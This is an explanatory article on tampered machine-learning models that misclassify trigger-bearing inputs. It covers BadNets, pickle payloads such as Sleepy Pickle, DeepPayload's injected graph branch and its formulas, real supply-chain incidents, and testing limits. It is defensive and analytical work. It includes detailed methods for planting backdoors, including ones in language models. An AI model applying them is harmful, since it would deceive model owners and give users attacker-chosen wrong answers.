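# Tampered models that misclassify chosen inputs: how it is done, where it does harm and what testing can catch

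## What is a tampered model, and how can it misclassify only chosen inputs?

A tampered model is a machine-learning model that someone has altered without its owner's consent. The alteration can be in the model's file, its structure, the numbers it has learned or the code that runs it. A backdoor is a hidden alteration that makes the model give an answer of the attacker's choosing on some inputs and behave normally on the rest, which makes it harder for the owner to notice than a change that simply breaks the model. The feature of an input that activates a backdoor is called its trigger. The standard example is a road-sign classifier that computer scientists at New York University built in 2017, which handles ordinary signs well but labels a stop sign as a speed limit once someone sticks a yellow note on it. Later researchers still treat it as the starting point.

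### The parts of a classifier

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x, such as a photograph, a scan or a payment record, and returns one label from a fixed list. An image classifier receives the picture as a list of numbers, computes a score for each label and returns the label with the highest score.

Most image classifiers are neural networks, which compute those scores in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, called weights, adds constants, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the result to the next layer. The architecture specifies how many layers there are, how wide they are and how they connect. Training keeps the architecture fixed and adjusts the weights until the outputs on a set of labelled examples are close to the correct labels. The architecture and weights together determine f.

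A model's calculation forms a computational graph, the network of mathematical operations that turns an input into an output. A model file stores the weights and, in some formats, the graph. One such format, ONNX, lets a model trained in one software framework run in many others (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, 2025).

Training a model from scratch is expensive, so many users download an existing one and train it further on their own data, which is called fine-tuning. A common way to fine-tune image models is to leave the early layers unchanged and retrain only the last few, so whatever the early layers contain carries over to the new model.

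### Defining and measuring a backdoor

Write f for the original model and f′ for the altered one. Let T be the operation that puts the trigger into an input (pasting a sticker onto a sign, say) and let t be the target class, the label the attacker wants. A perfect backdoor meets two conditions:

f′(x) = f(x) for every clean input x

f′(T(x)) = t for every input x

Real backdoors meet both conditions only approximately. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines a backdoor so that the altered function may differ from the original with probability at most ε on inputs drawn from the usual distribution, but must differ on the trigger. The definition applies however the attacker produced the altered function, so it covers edited weights and added operations as well as corrupted training data. If ε is 0.001, someone who ran both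 models on 1,000 ordinary inputs would expect at most one disagreement, and an owner who has only the tampered copy cannot make that comparison.

Researchers grade backdoors by two measures:

clean accuracy = clean inputs classified correctly ÷ all clean inputs

attack success rate = triggered inputs that receive t ÷ all triggered inputs whose true class is not t

Suppose a test set holds 10,000 clean images. The model classifies 9,500 of them correctly before the tampering and 9,490 after it, so clean accuracy falls from 95.0% to 94.9%. This drop would not raise suspicion, because an untampered model's accuracy would typically change by twice as much on a fresh set of 10,000 images through sampling chance. The tester then adds the trigger to 200 images, none of which belongs to the target class. The model assigns 196 of them to that class, an attack success rate of 98%.

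Both measures can be misleading. Clean accuracy compares the model's answers with the true labels, not with the original model's answers, so the two models in the example could disagree on as few as 10 clean images, or as many as 1,010 if they never err on the same image. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines the attack success rate over all triggered inputs, including those that already belonged to the target class. By that definition, a flawless model with no backdoor would score 10% if there were ten equally common classes.

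### BadNets

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) considers a user who lacks the computing power to train a network, so sends the architecture and training data to an outside firm and gets weights back. The user tests the model on labelled images kept in reserve and accepts it if the accuracy is high enough. A dishonest firm therefore has to return weights that are accurate enough on images it has never seen.

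An easy way to build a model with a backdoor is to take an untampered network, add a second network that only detects the trigger, and add a final step that outputs the target class whenever the detector fires. An attacker who can change the architecture can do this, but Gu and his co-authors ruled it out because, in their scenario, the user had fixed the architecture and would notice the extra parts. They wanted to know whether the weights of one ordinary network could both classify normal inputs and detect the trigger.

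Ordinary training was enough to find such weights. The researchers copied a random share of the training images, added the trigger to the copies, gave them false labels and trained the network on the clean and altered images together. Their first trial used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits on which the untampered network was 99.5% accurate. The trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is dark in every clean image. They tried all 90 pairings of a true digit with a false one. The error on clean digits was never more than 0.17 percentage points above the untampered network's, and at most 0.09% of triggered digits did not get the false label. The attack worked even when triggered images made up 10% of the training set.

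This works because training strengthens any feature that helps to predict the labels, and a bright corner pixel predicted the false label perfectly. Gu and colleagues found that some first-layer filters in the digit network were dedicated to the trigger. The filters in their road-sign network were less clear-cut, but groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer (the last of the layers that extract visual features) were active only when the trigger was present. A part of the network that stays inactive on clean inputs doesn't change their scores, so the same weights can classify nearly all inputs correctly and still misclassify those that contain the trigger.

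The road-sign network learned from 8,612 images of American signs in three classes: stop, speed limit and warning. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note.

| Model | Clean accuracy, average | Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs | Triggered stop signs classified as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest network | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
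| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

Average accuracy barely changed, except with the bomb as the trigger. In the speed-limit column, accuracy fell by 4 to 12 points, which might have made a user suspicious if they knew how an untampered model scores on each class. The researchers also stuck a Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled it a speed limit with 95% confidence. They tested only one sign this way, but the result shows that a physical object can also work as a trigger.

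They then tested whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning. A user downloads the American network, keeps its convolutional layers and retrains the remaining ones on clean pictures of Swedish signs, which fall into five classes. *BadNets* (Gu and colleagues) and its longer journal version (Gu, Liu and colleagues) both report an average accuracy loss of 25% on triggered signs, a figure often quoted without its conditions. With the plain backdoor, the retrained network scored 61.6% on triggered Swedish signs, compared with 70.2% for one retrained from an untampered network. The researchers then multiplied the incoming weights of the trigger neurons by 20 before the user downloaded the model. Accuracy on triggered signs fell to 45.1%, about 25 points below the untampered network's score. Accuracy on clean signs also fell, to 68.3% against the untampered network's 72.7%. The retrained network still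 tended to be wrong when the trigger appeared, but the experiment did not test whether the attacker could still choose the label.

The user also left most of the network untouched, which helped the attacker. Childress and colleagues report a later experiment by Langford and co-workers, who wiped all the weights and retrained on clean data. The success rate of a BadNets-style backdoor dropped below 2%, while a backdoor built into the architecture kept a rate of 96.2%.

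### Kinds of trigger

A bright pixel works as a trigger if the attacker can edit the image file. Triggers need not be visible. Abbasi and colleagues describe triggers blended faintly across the whole picture, slight geometric warps, and generators that make a different trigger for every image.

Physical objects such as sunglasses, stickers and printed T-shirts have served as triggers, but they have to work when seen through a camera. Abbasi and colleagues review evidence that such objects can be highly effective under many conditions but are sensitive to placement, viewpoint and image quality.

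Some triggers are natural features that look ordinary in the right scene. *Revealing Perceptible Backdoors, without the Training Set* (2019) gives the example of a bird in the sky. The bird goes unnoticed in classes whose pictures mostly show sky but would look out of place in an underwater scene, so the attacker has to match the trigger to the classes under attack.

In tables of data, the trigger is a combination of field values, such as a particular amount together with a particular merchant code. The attack in *CatBack* (2025) works on tables that mix numbers with categories. The problem is not confined to neural networks. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reviews earlier work by Pleiter and colleagues, who created strong backdoors in XGBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees. In one variant, every label in the poisoned training data stayed correct.

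Triggers also differ in which inputs they work on. With a class-agnostic backdoor, the model assigns the target class to any input that carries the trigger, while a class-specific backdoor works only if the input also comes from a particular class. Most published attacks and defences concern the class-agnostic kind, according to the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020).

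A class-specific backdoor can make a face recognition system identify person A as person D whenever A wears a certain pair of sunglasses, while still identifying person B correctly in the same sunglasses. To get this effect, the attacker adds training pictures of B and others wearing the sunglasses, labeled with their correct names. *CASSOCK* (2022) and related papers call these pictures cover samples. Because the sunglasses alone no longer predict the label, the network has to learn the combination of person A and the sunglasses. In *One-to-Multiple Clean-Label Image Camouflage (OmClic) based Backdoor Attack on Deep Learning* (2023), one such backdoor succeeded on 97.2% of pictures of the chosen person with the trigger and 1.7% of everyone else's. Adding more cover samples made it more selective but less reliable, with these rates falling as low as 75.8% and 0.6%.

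### Attacks and errors that resemble a backdoor

An adversarial example is an input altered to make an untampered model misclassify it. NIST, the US standards institute, gives the example of stray road markings that could steer a driverless car towards oncoming traffic. The attacker has to search for a pattern that the model happens to misclassify, whereas the builder of a backdoor picks the pattern first and makes the model respond to it. *NTD* (2021) points out that a backdoor therefore does not carry over to other models, while an adversarial example found on one model may well fool another. Gu and colleagues called adversarial inputs "bugs in non-malicious models" and expected backdoors to remain a threat even if someone fixed the bugs, because a classifier is meant to treat inputs with a certain property differently.

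Data poisoning, the corruption of training data, is one way to create a backdoor. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) lets the attacker change a fraction α of the training set, so an α of 1% allows changes to 500 of 50,000 examples. Other methods leave the data unchanged. The trainer in BadNets could set weights by hand, and *CatBack* lists changes to the code that loads the data. Poisoning can also do harm without a backdoor, for example by making a model consistently bad at one class, which ordinary validation would reveal. A firm that unknowingly trains on data poisoned to create a backdoor ends up with a backdoored model even if nobody alters the model after training.

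Ordinary errors are harder to distinguish from a backdoor's by inspection. The untampered model in the worked example was wrong 500 times in 10,000, and ordinary errors can cluster just as a backdoor's do, for instance on pictures from one make of camera. But someone chose the backdoor's errors and can trigger them at will.

A borderline case from October 2026 also relies on a model's existing quirks. In *Everyone's a little bit racist*, Cerreta and Costa (2026) claim a backdoor that requires installing nothing, but their tool disguises the inputs to an unmodified image filter and reinterprets its outputs as answers to another question. After some ten million queries, it sorted faces by ethnicity with up to 86% accuracy and by age or gender with about 65%. This gives the attacker free use of the model but gives no other user a wrong answer.

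### The two powers an attacker needs

To use a backdoor, an attacker must alter the model at some point between its training and its running, and must also get the trigger into an input when the model is used. Different people can carry out these two steps, years apart.

The second is harder with some triggers than with others. Anyone can put a sticker on a street sign, and an applicant fills in his own form, but an attacker who uses a pattern of exact pixel values needs access to the image after the camera has taken it. If the trigger is a natural feature such as a bird, the attacker may not need to do anything, but he gives up control over when the backdoor fires. A trigger that often appears by chance can also expose the backdoor, because unexplained errors lead people to look for a cause. Gu and his co-authors therefore first made sure that the corner they had chosen was dark in all the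 clean digits.

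## How does an attacker get into a model, and has it happened outside research?

Many people and tools handle a model between training and use, and an attacker could alter it through any of them. Outside research, attackers have put malicious code into model files and into software that AI developers install. That code stole data or opened computers to remote control. In another case, an intern disrupted training runs at their company. No public report on these cases describes a model that misclassified inputs an attacker had chosen.

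### From the training code to the chip

*Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles* (Langford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical operator who monitors a private road by reading number plates automatically. A driver who often uses the road wants to stay off the record. One of his options is to upload a model that reports a wrong number when there is a sticker next to the plate. The operator then downloads the model, fine-tunes it on local pictures and installs it.

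An attacker who worked for the operator could edit the training code. Langford and colleagues list published backdoor attacks on the loss function, which scores a model's errors during training, and on the augmentation routine, which makes altered copies of the training pictures. Another attack changes only the sampler, which picks the order in which the model sees its examples. The pictures and labels stay the same, but their order imitates the effect of training on examples that contain the trigger. Anyone who writes a software package that the training code loads has much the same access as an employee.

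Shared architecture code lets strangers tamper with an operator's model. Few users design their own networks. They load a definition from a hub, copy one from GitHub, or download one complete with weights, and they rarely edit it because small changes can greatly affect performance. Even honest copies differ. Langford and colleagues point out that PyTorch, a major framework for building neural networks, has a version of the standard image network ResNet-18 on its hub that matches neither the original paper nor a popular community version. An unfamiliar operation in the code therefore doesn't by itself suggest tampering, and operators may feel safe because they train the model on their own machines with their own data.

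On a model hub such as Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, the publisher controls the file, and so does anyone who steals the publisher's password. Langford and colleagues also describe "AIJacking", in which attackers re-register the name of a model that used to be on the hub. Programs that fetch the model by name then download the attacker's version. Companies also keep private stores, and ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by the US non-profit MITRE, includes the case of an attacker who overwrites a container image, a ready-to-run package of software that may contain a model.

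After training, developers often convert a model to another format, round its weights to save memory (quantisation) and compile it for a particular processor. Whoever controls the tool used for any of these steps can add a backdoor to a clean model. Childress and colleagues note that a reviewer who reads only the source code will miss the backdoor, because it first appears in the converted or compiled version.

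The finished model may then be included in a phone app, where either the app's developer or an attacker who can replace the package or an update can choose which model the user gets. In a 2021 study, Microsoft researchers examined apps from Google Play and identified 54 that were vulnerable to "neural payload injection", the addition of a malicious network to the model in the app. The study's ATLAS entry, reproduced by PromptRiskDB, classes it as an exercise, so it doesn't show that anyone had attacked the apps.

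An attacker can tamper with a model even after it reaches the device intact. A program with enough access to the machine can alter the weights in memory without changing the stored file. Childress and colleagues cite work by Qi and co-workers, who added a tiny malicious network at deployment and reached an attack success rate of 100%.

The chip is the last point of access. Its designers and manufacturers can build malicious logic into it. Some chips for running neural networks can be reprogrammed after manufacture, so the supplier of their configuration file can also add malicious logic. Software that inspects the model cannot detect this logic.

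### Code that runs on loading

Of these routes, the model file has the best-documented record of abuse, because some file formats contain instructions as well as data. The standard example is pickle, Python's built-in method for saving objects to a file and restoring them. A pickle file is a list of instructions that Python follows to rebuild the object. An attacker can add instructions that run any Python code on the user's computer as the file opens. *Models Are Codes (2024)* lists installing backdoors, theft and ransomware among the possible aims of such code.

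Pickle was never meant for files from untrusted sources. ReversingLabs, a security company, points out that this restriction conflicts with the purpose of an open platform where people share models. Trail of Bits, another security company, warned in *Never a dill moment* (2021) that pickled models let attackers poison weights and plant malicious code in a running model.

Trail of Bits' *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks* (2024) demonstrates an attack that the company named Sleepy Pickle. The attacker inserts a payload, code that runs when the file is loaded, into an ordinary model saved as a pickle file. The attacker then gets the file to the victim, for example by intercepting a download or compromising a supplier. When the victim's program loads the file, it rebuilds the model and runs the payload, which alters the model in memory.

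The payload can do this in two ways. It can overwrite some of the weights, which plants the same kind of backdoor that Gu and colleagues created by training. Or it can leave the weights alone and replace the function that the program calls to get a prediction. Let d be a small detector that returns 1 if it finds the trigger and 0 if it doesn't. With f and t as before, the replacement is

f′(x) = t if d(x) = 1

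f′(x) = f(x) if d(x) = 0

The original model still classifies ordinary inputs, so clean accuracy can change only on inputs where d fires by mistake. If that happens once in 100,000 clean inputs, a tester with 10,000 clean images has about a 90% chance of seeing no difference. The attacker doesn't have to train anything, and the attack success rate depends only on how well d recognises the trigger.

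Trail of Bits tried both methods on language models in three demonstrations. In the first, its researchers changed a few weights of GPT-2-XL, an older text generator, to make it output the claim that drinking bleach cures flu, while its other knowledge stayed intact. The payload made the file less than 0.1% larger, and whether it took effect depended on the computer's time zone. In the second, a replaced function recorded what users typed and released it when a document contained a secret word. The third added malicious links to summaries of web pages. The demonstrations come from a vendor and none involves a classifier, but the secret word works as a trigger does. A function replaced in the same way could return a false label instead of stolen text.

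Trail of Bits says that because the tampering happens in memory, it leaves no trace on disk and a static comparison cannot detect the changes to the model. This is true of the altered model, but the payload stays in the file, so someone with a trusted copy of the original could still see that the two files differ. That check fails if the payload comes in a different file. Trail of Bits notes that a pickle file containing no model can still corrupt one that the same program has loaded.

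MITRE's ATLAS divides what Sleepy Pickle does among several entries. The closest to payload injection is *Modify AI Model Architecture*, which covers adding or removing layers, adding processing before or after the model, and inserting a separate network into the computational graph to change the output for some inputs. Each entry has a maturity label, the highest of which, "Realized", means use in real incidents.

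| ATLAS entry | What the attacker alters | Label, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Embed Malware | The model file, by adding malicious code | Realized |
| Training Data Poisoning | The data for training or fine-tuning | Realized |
| Poison AI Model | The weights, directly or through training | Demonstrated |
| Modify AI Model Architecture | The layers, the graph or the processing around them | Demonstrated |
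| Hardware | The chips on which the model runs | Feasible |

The label for data poisoning needs careful reading because that entry also covers bias and general damage to performance, which require no trigger. The label for direct changes to weights or architecture is one level below the label for real use.

### What data-only formats leave open

Hugging Face designed Safetensors, a data-only format, to replace pickle. It stores a model's weights and no executable code, which leaves no place for a payload. HiddenLayer, a security company that studies attacks on models, considers the format safe to load as far as it knows. Trail of Bits recommends Safetensors and thinks a determined attacker can get round both pickle scanners and restricted loaders.

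Safetensors does not prevent tampering with a model's weights. If Gu and colleagues had saved their road-sign network in this format, it would have misread the same stop signs. The file also leaves out the architecture, so the user still has to get that code elsewhere. ONNX files include the architecture as a graph built from a fixed set of operations. This makes it hard to hide arbitrary code in the file, but an attacker can still use those operations to inject a branch that detects a trigger and replaces the output.

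Models also come with supporting files that an attacker can change. MITRE's entry on unsafe AI artifacts, revised in July 2026, includes configuration, the code that prepares inputs and the code that processes outputs. The attacker may not need a software flaw, because the program uses these files as its designers intended. In the number-plate example, a preparation step that recognised the sticker and blurred one digit would cause a misreading without any change to the published weights. For language models, the supporting files include the template that assembles the text the model receives. MITRE gave changes to this template their own entry in July 2026.

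Converting a pickle file to a safer format can also bring the old risk back, because the conversion tool may have to open the pickle first. HiddenLayer treats Hugging Face's own conversion service as a possible way in. Zero Day Initiative's advisory *(0Day) Hugging Face Transformers X-CLIP Checkpoint Conversion Deserialization of Untrusted Data* (2025) describes a more recent example in a widely used model library. If a user opens a malicious file, the attacker's code runs with the same permissions as the program doing the conversion. Even a model that arrived safely in Safetensors is still exposed to any pickle file that the same program loads afterwards.

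### Incidents outside research

PyTorch's nightly builds, the test versions that come out every day, relied on a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch distributed from its own server. In the PyTorch compromise of December 2022, someone uploaded a different package with the same name to the main public index for Python software. The standard installer gave that index priority, so people who installed the Linux nightly build between 25 and 30 December got that package instead of PyTorch's. The stable version was unaffected.

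The package contained a program that collected the user name, the environment variables (settings in which developers often keep passwords), the SSH keys that give access to other computers, and up to 1,000 files from the user's home directory. It sent this data out disguised as requests for internet addresses. The program ran only if the user's code imported the package, which PyTorch did not do by default. According to Wiz's *PyTorch nightly torchtriton dependency compromise* (2022), the package's creator denied malicious intent and claimed to have deleted the data. PyTorch did not report that the program altered any models. But the program had access to files on machines where people build models, and stolen keys could have let someone change a model later.

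Malicious models on Hugging Face have followed a similar pattern. In early 2025 ReversingLabs found two pickled models containing code that opened a web shell, which lets an outsider send commands to the computer. CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles* quotes Karlo Zanki, the engineer who analysed them, as saying that they looked more like a test of a new method than an active attack. Rapid7, another security company, found PyTorch model files on the same site that installed remote-access trojans, programs that give an attacker control of the machine. In both cases the model was used to deliver malicious code to the computer, and the reports mention no change to the model's answers.

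The sabotage at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was closer to tampering with a model. According to Yicai's *TikTok Owner ByteDance Confirms Intern Sabotaged AI Model Training*, the company confirmed on 19 October 2024 that an intern had interfered with model training in his commercial technology team and that it had dismissed him in August, but it did not confirm how he had interfered. TechNode's *Doctoral intern dismissed for disrupting ByteDance AI training* (2024) reports that he was unhappy with how the team shared out its resources and used a vulnerability in Hugging Face to put destructive code into a shared model.

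A message on WeChat claimed that the sabotage had affected more than 8,000 GPUs, the chips that do the training, and had cost tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called both figures "seriously exaggerated" and said that its large models and commercial projects were unharmed, according to Rogelberg (2024), in *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*. The company then sued the former intern for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), plus expenses and a public apology, over alleged tampering in June and July, according to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024). Insurance Journal (2024) reports that ByteDance accused him of deliberate sabotage through code manipulation and unauthorised changes.

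It is unclear from these accounts what the code did to the model. According to the WeChat message, it was meant to make training results unreliable, which would be general damage, and none of the reports mentions a trigger or a target class. But the case shows that an insider with modest rank could alter a training run at a large AI company. Planting a backdoor would have required similar access.

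ATLAS also cites a 2025 security update for Amazon's Q Developer, a coding assistant, as an example of attackers compromising a legitimate package. MITRE files that case under AI software, not manipulated models. Microsoft has demonstrated how to plant backdoors by editing a handful of weights but has not seen attackers use the technique, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*.

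Childress and colleagues' own list of real-world incidents includes the PyTorch compromise, malware in Hugging Face models from February 2024, and backdoors in the model collection of TrojAI, a US government research programme. The TrojAI backdoors are not evidence of an attack, because the programme's organisers plant them so that researchers can test ways of finding them.

### The Guardian scan and the SoccerTwos file

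The largest figures in this field come from Guardian, Protect AI's commercial scanner, which checks models on Hugging Face. The company's *4M Models Scanned* reports that by 1 April 2025 Guardian had examined 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories and found about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models.

These findings show what the files could do, not whether anyone intended an attack. Guardian treats any ability to run arbitrary code as unsafe "regardless of intent", because attackers can make harmful code look innocent, so a harmless model in an old format can add to the total. The total also mixes very different problems, from archives that write files where they shouldn't to suspicious paths in a model's graph, and Protect AI doesn't say how many issues were of each kind. An earlier Protect AI scan also measured what files could do. It found functions that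 could execute arbitrary code in 3,354 of more than 400,000 models, or under 1%.

Some of Guardian's findings do concern backdoors in the narrower sense. The scanner labelled SoccerTwos.onnx, a public model for players in a simulated football game, as suspicious because it "contains architectural backdoor". According to Palo Alto Networks' *Understanding Model Threats*, such a backdoor is typically a parallel path from the model's input to its output that stays inactive until a trigger appears. Harmless networks can have parallel paths too. Many image models use skip connections, which carry information past one or more layers, and Childress and colleagues describe these as benign and common. They also note that no public analysis has shown that anyone can trigger the dormant branches in the flagged models, so they class them as suspicious rather than as confirmed exploits. Confirming a backdoor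 in SoccerTwos would require finding an input that activates the branch and changes the output in a way the model's designers did not intend.

### How much the lack of a confirmed case proves

The private road example shows why a successful attack might never make the news. If a plate reader normally misreads one plate in twenty, its operator has no reason to investigate a few more errors, even if they all involve the same car.

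Suppose attackers carry out n attacks and investigators expose each one with probability q, independently of the others. The chance that all of them stay hidden is

(1 − q)ⁿ

If each attack independently has a 20% chance of being confirmed, the chance that none has been confirmed falls below 5% after 14 attacks. If each has a 1% chance, it takes about 300 attacks. Nobody has measured how likely an attack is to be confirmed. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore good evidence that frequent, careless attacks aren't happening, but it does little to rule out a few careful ones.

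The value of q also depends on the route. Anyone can read the code in a pickle file on a public site, and security companies do. ReversingLabs and Rapid7 found tools for controlling computers, although the same files could have held a payload that patched weights. This is some evidence that such payloads are rare, at least on public hubs. Altered weights, however, contain no code to read, and outside researchers rarely see the models that companies keep to themselves. The ByteDance case came to light after an intern had disrupted training, which colleagues are far more likely to notice than a model that trains normally and fails only when an image contains a particular sticker.

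Motive may explain part of the pattern. An attacker whose code already runs on a company's computer can steal passwords straight away, while a backdoor is useful only if someone later presents the trigger and gains from the error. Trail of Bits, which sells security services, argues that a backdoor can sometimes be the better option. Firewalls and isolated environments often stop ordinary malware from doing much, but a tampered model gives its false answers through the application's normal output, which those defences don't check. Some attackers, like the driver on the private road, want only the wrong answer and would have little use for stolen passwords.

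## How does a branch added to the model's graph override its decision?

Sleepy Pickle's replacement function is in effect an "if" statement, which the attacker can write because the payload runs as Python code. But many deployed models come as a computational graph that runs the same arithmetic on every input, so the attacker has no obvious place for an "if". An injected branch uses multiplication instead. The altered graph computes both the model's answer and the attacker's for every input, and multiplies one of them by zero.

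### Choosing an answer by multiplication

*DeepPayload* (Li, Hua and colleagues, 2021) develops this attack for the models inside phone apps. The attacker has the compiled model file but no training data. BadNets won't work here because it has to train the weights, and a compiled model's weights are frozen. The *DeepPayload* attack therefore changes the graph and leaves the weights alone.

The attacker's tool first converts the file back into a graph of operations. It identifies the input as the node with nothing leading into it and the output as the node with nothing leading out, so the attacker doesn't have to understand the operations between them. The tool then adds a second path from the input to the output. One operation on this path resizes the picture to 160 by 160 pixels, and a small network g, the trigger detector, returns a number between 0 and 1 for how likely the picture is to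 contain the trigger. The last few operations choose between the original output f(x) and a fixed output t that the attacker has stored in the graph. The tool recompiles the result, and the new file replaces the old one in the app.

The choice works like this:

m = 1 if g(x) > 0.5, and m = 0 otherwise

y = m·t + (1 − m)·f(x)

Li and colleagues' running example is a classifier for cats and dogs. The attacker wants the answer "dog" whenever a red alert icon is in the picture, and stores t = (0.01, 0.99), where the first number is the score for "cat" and the second the score for "dog". Suppose that a picture of a cat gives f(x) = (0.9, 0.1). Without the icon, the detector returns 0.02, so m is 0:

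y = 0·(0.01, 0.99) + 1·(0.9, 0.1) = (0.9, 0.1)

Someone then holds the icon next to the cat. The detector returns 0.97, so m is 1:

y = 1·(0.01, 0.99) + 0·(0.9, 0.1) = (0.01, 0.99)

The original model may still give "cat" a score of 0.9, but the multiplication by zero erases that score. A branch at the output works equally well on clear and ambiguous pictures because, unlike a backdoor in the weights, it doesn't have to outweigh the evidence for the true class.

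The rounding of g to 0 or 1 is important. If the attacker used g itself in place of m, the clean picture would score (0.8822, 0.1178), and every score the model produced would be slightly off. With m at exactly 0, the output is the original output, and even someone who compared the scores of both models on clean inputs would find no difference unless the detector made a mistake. Rounding would get in the way of training, which needs functions that change smoothly, but the host model's training is already over. (The pseudocode that Li and colleagues print leaves out the threshold. As written, it would switch to t for any positive g, including the 0.02 above. Their text gives 0.5.)

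### A detector that works through a camera

Since the selection is exact, the attack succeeds as often as g detects the trigger. BadNets-style experiments usually put the trigger at a fixed position in the image file. Li and colleagues wanted the trigger to be a real object that could appear anywhere in a camera's view, at any size.

They assumed the attacker has five photographs of the object. They pasted the object into 13,394 pictures from ImageNet, a large public image collection, and varied its size, slant and brightness. They also pasted other objects into the same pictures, so that the detector would not learn to respond to anything pasted. The detector is tiny, with 30,625 parameters. At several depths it keeps only the strongest response from anywhere in the picture, so that a small object in a corner counts as much as a large one in the middle. Each response covers a patch of the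 picture, from 7 by 7 pixels at the shallowest of these depths to 91 by 91 at the deepest. Training took about an hour. A standard network with some 2.3 million parameters, trained on the same pictures, missed the trigger more often for all three objects they tried.

Thirty volunteers were each asked for 12 photographs to test the detector, taken indoors, outdoors and as portraits. A quarter were to contain no trigger. The others each contained one of three objects: an alert icon on a phone screen, a handwritten letter T or a face mask. The volunteers made or found the objects themselves.

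| Trigger | Recall | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert icon on a phone | 89.3% | 97.4% | 93.5% |
| Handwritten T | 58.1% | 98.0% | 78.5% |
| Face mask | 73.2% | 85.7% | 81.0% |

Recall is the share of photographs containing the trigger in which the detector found it, so it corresponds to the attack success rate. Precision is the share of the detector's alarms that were correct. Accuracy is the share of all photographs, with and without the trigger, that the detector judged correctly.

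The 93.5% success rate in the paper's summary is the detector's accuracy for the icon, the best of the three triggers. The published percentages fit a test in which the detector found the icon in 75 of the 84 photographs that contained it and correctly rejected 84 of the 86 that did not. This gives (75 + 84) ÷ 170 = 93.5%, with more than half of the correct judgements coming from photographs without the icon. The attack itself worked in 75 of 84 cases, or 89.3%. With the handwritten letter as the trigger, it failed about four times in ten.

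Li and colleagues point out that an attacker can improve these odds by choosing the size, angle and lighting of the object. More photographs of the trigger also help, though for the icon accuracy hardly rose after about ten. They did not repeat this test for the letter or the mask, whose appearance varies much more between people.

### What the branch costs the host model

Li and colleagues added the icon detector to five widely used image classifiers and ran each on 2,000 ImageNet pictures.

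| Host model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Added delay per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 65.3% | 64.2% | 0.9 ms |
| NASNetMobile | 71.3% | 69.9% | 0.3 ms |
| InceptionV3 | 75.8% | 74.5% | 0.7 ms |
| ResNet50 | 68.9% | 68.0% | 0.2 ms |
| VGG16 | 63.7% | 62.8% | 1.3 ms |

No user would notice a delay of under 2 milliseconds. The loss of 0.9 to 1.4 percentage points comes from false alarms. When g fires on a picture without the icon, the graph replaces what may have been a correct answer with t. Let A be the host's accuracy and a the share of clean pictures that set off a false alarm. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so t is almost never right by luck, and the new accuracy is about

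A′ = (1 − a)·A

For MobileNetV2, solving 64.2 = (1 − a) × 65.3 gives a false-alarm rate, a, of 1.7%. The rates for the other four models are between 1.3% and 2.0%, roughly what two mistakes in 86 photographs would suggest. An attacker can lower the rate by raising the threshold above 0.5, but then the detector misses more real triggers.

A one-point drop in accuracy on 2,000 pictures could be due to sampling chance. But every false alarm returns the same label with the same scores, so an owner who looked at which wrong answers the model gave, as well as how many, would have a better chance of noticing the tampering.

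Li and colleagues measured these effects on the host model only with the icon. The face mask would have reduced accuracy much more. Its figures are consistent with ten false alarms in 86 clean photographs, and at that rate a host model with 70% accuracy would lose about eight percentage points. People wearing masks for ordinary reasons would also trigger it. The small side effects and high success rate that people quote for DeepPayload therefore apply to a bright icon on a phone screen, the most conspicuous of the three objects.

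### The study of 116 Android apps

The 54 vulnerable apps in the ATLAS entry come from this work. The researchers collected 43,507 apps from Google Play and found 116 that contained a model in the format of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning framework, or its mobile version. A fully automatic program unpacked each app, added the branch to its model and repacked it.

| Result | Apps |
|---|---|
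| App ran normally with the altered model | 54 |
| App refused to run after repackaging | 34 |
| Tool could not decode the model | 18 |
| Model did not take colour pictures as input | 8 |
| Model used an incompatible number format | 2 |

A more complete tool would handle most of the 28 technical failures, so they offer little lasting protection. The 34 refusals came from real defences. For example, an app may check whether its package still carries the developer's signature and crash if it doesn't. Li and colleagues found no other protection in the sample that stopped their attack. They think an attacker could still reach the models in those apps by other routes, such as intercepting a download or altering files on the phone, but they didn't try this.

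"Success" in this count means that the app ran without crashing. The researchers did not present a trigger to all 54 apps, and they did not get altered apps onto anyone's phone. The tool failed on the driving-assistance and home-camera apps in the sample. Twenty-one of the 54 apps had more than 100,000 downloads, including a payment app with over 100 million. The medical apps were smaller, with at least 5,000 downloads for a skin-cancer detector and at least 500 for a screening app for diabetic eye disease. The researchers reported the problem to the developers and submitted the altered apps to VirusTotal, a service that runs many antivirus programs on a file. None of the programs flagged the apps. Li and colleagues had expected this, because antivirus programs check code and the attack had not changed any.

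The researchers tested three apps with a trigger. An app that reads traffic signs for drivers reported a stop sign with a sticker as "no stopping". An app that reads banknotes aloud for blind people identified a 20-euro note as 500 Hungarian forints. In the third, a face-login app, the model returns a list of numbers describing the face instead of a label, and the app lets the user in if this list is close enough to the owner's. The researchers ran a photograph of the owner through the model, stored the resulting list as t, and could then log in as the owner by holding up the trigger. The selection formula needed no change, because t can be any output of the right shape.

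### Branches written before training

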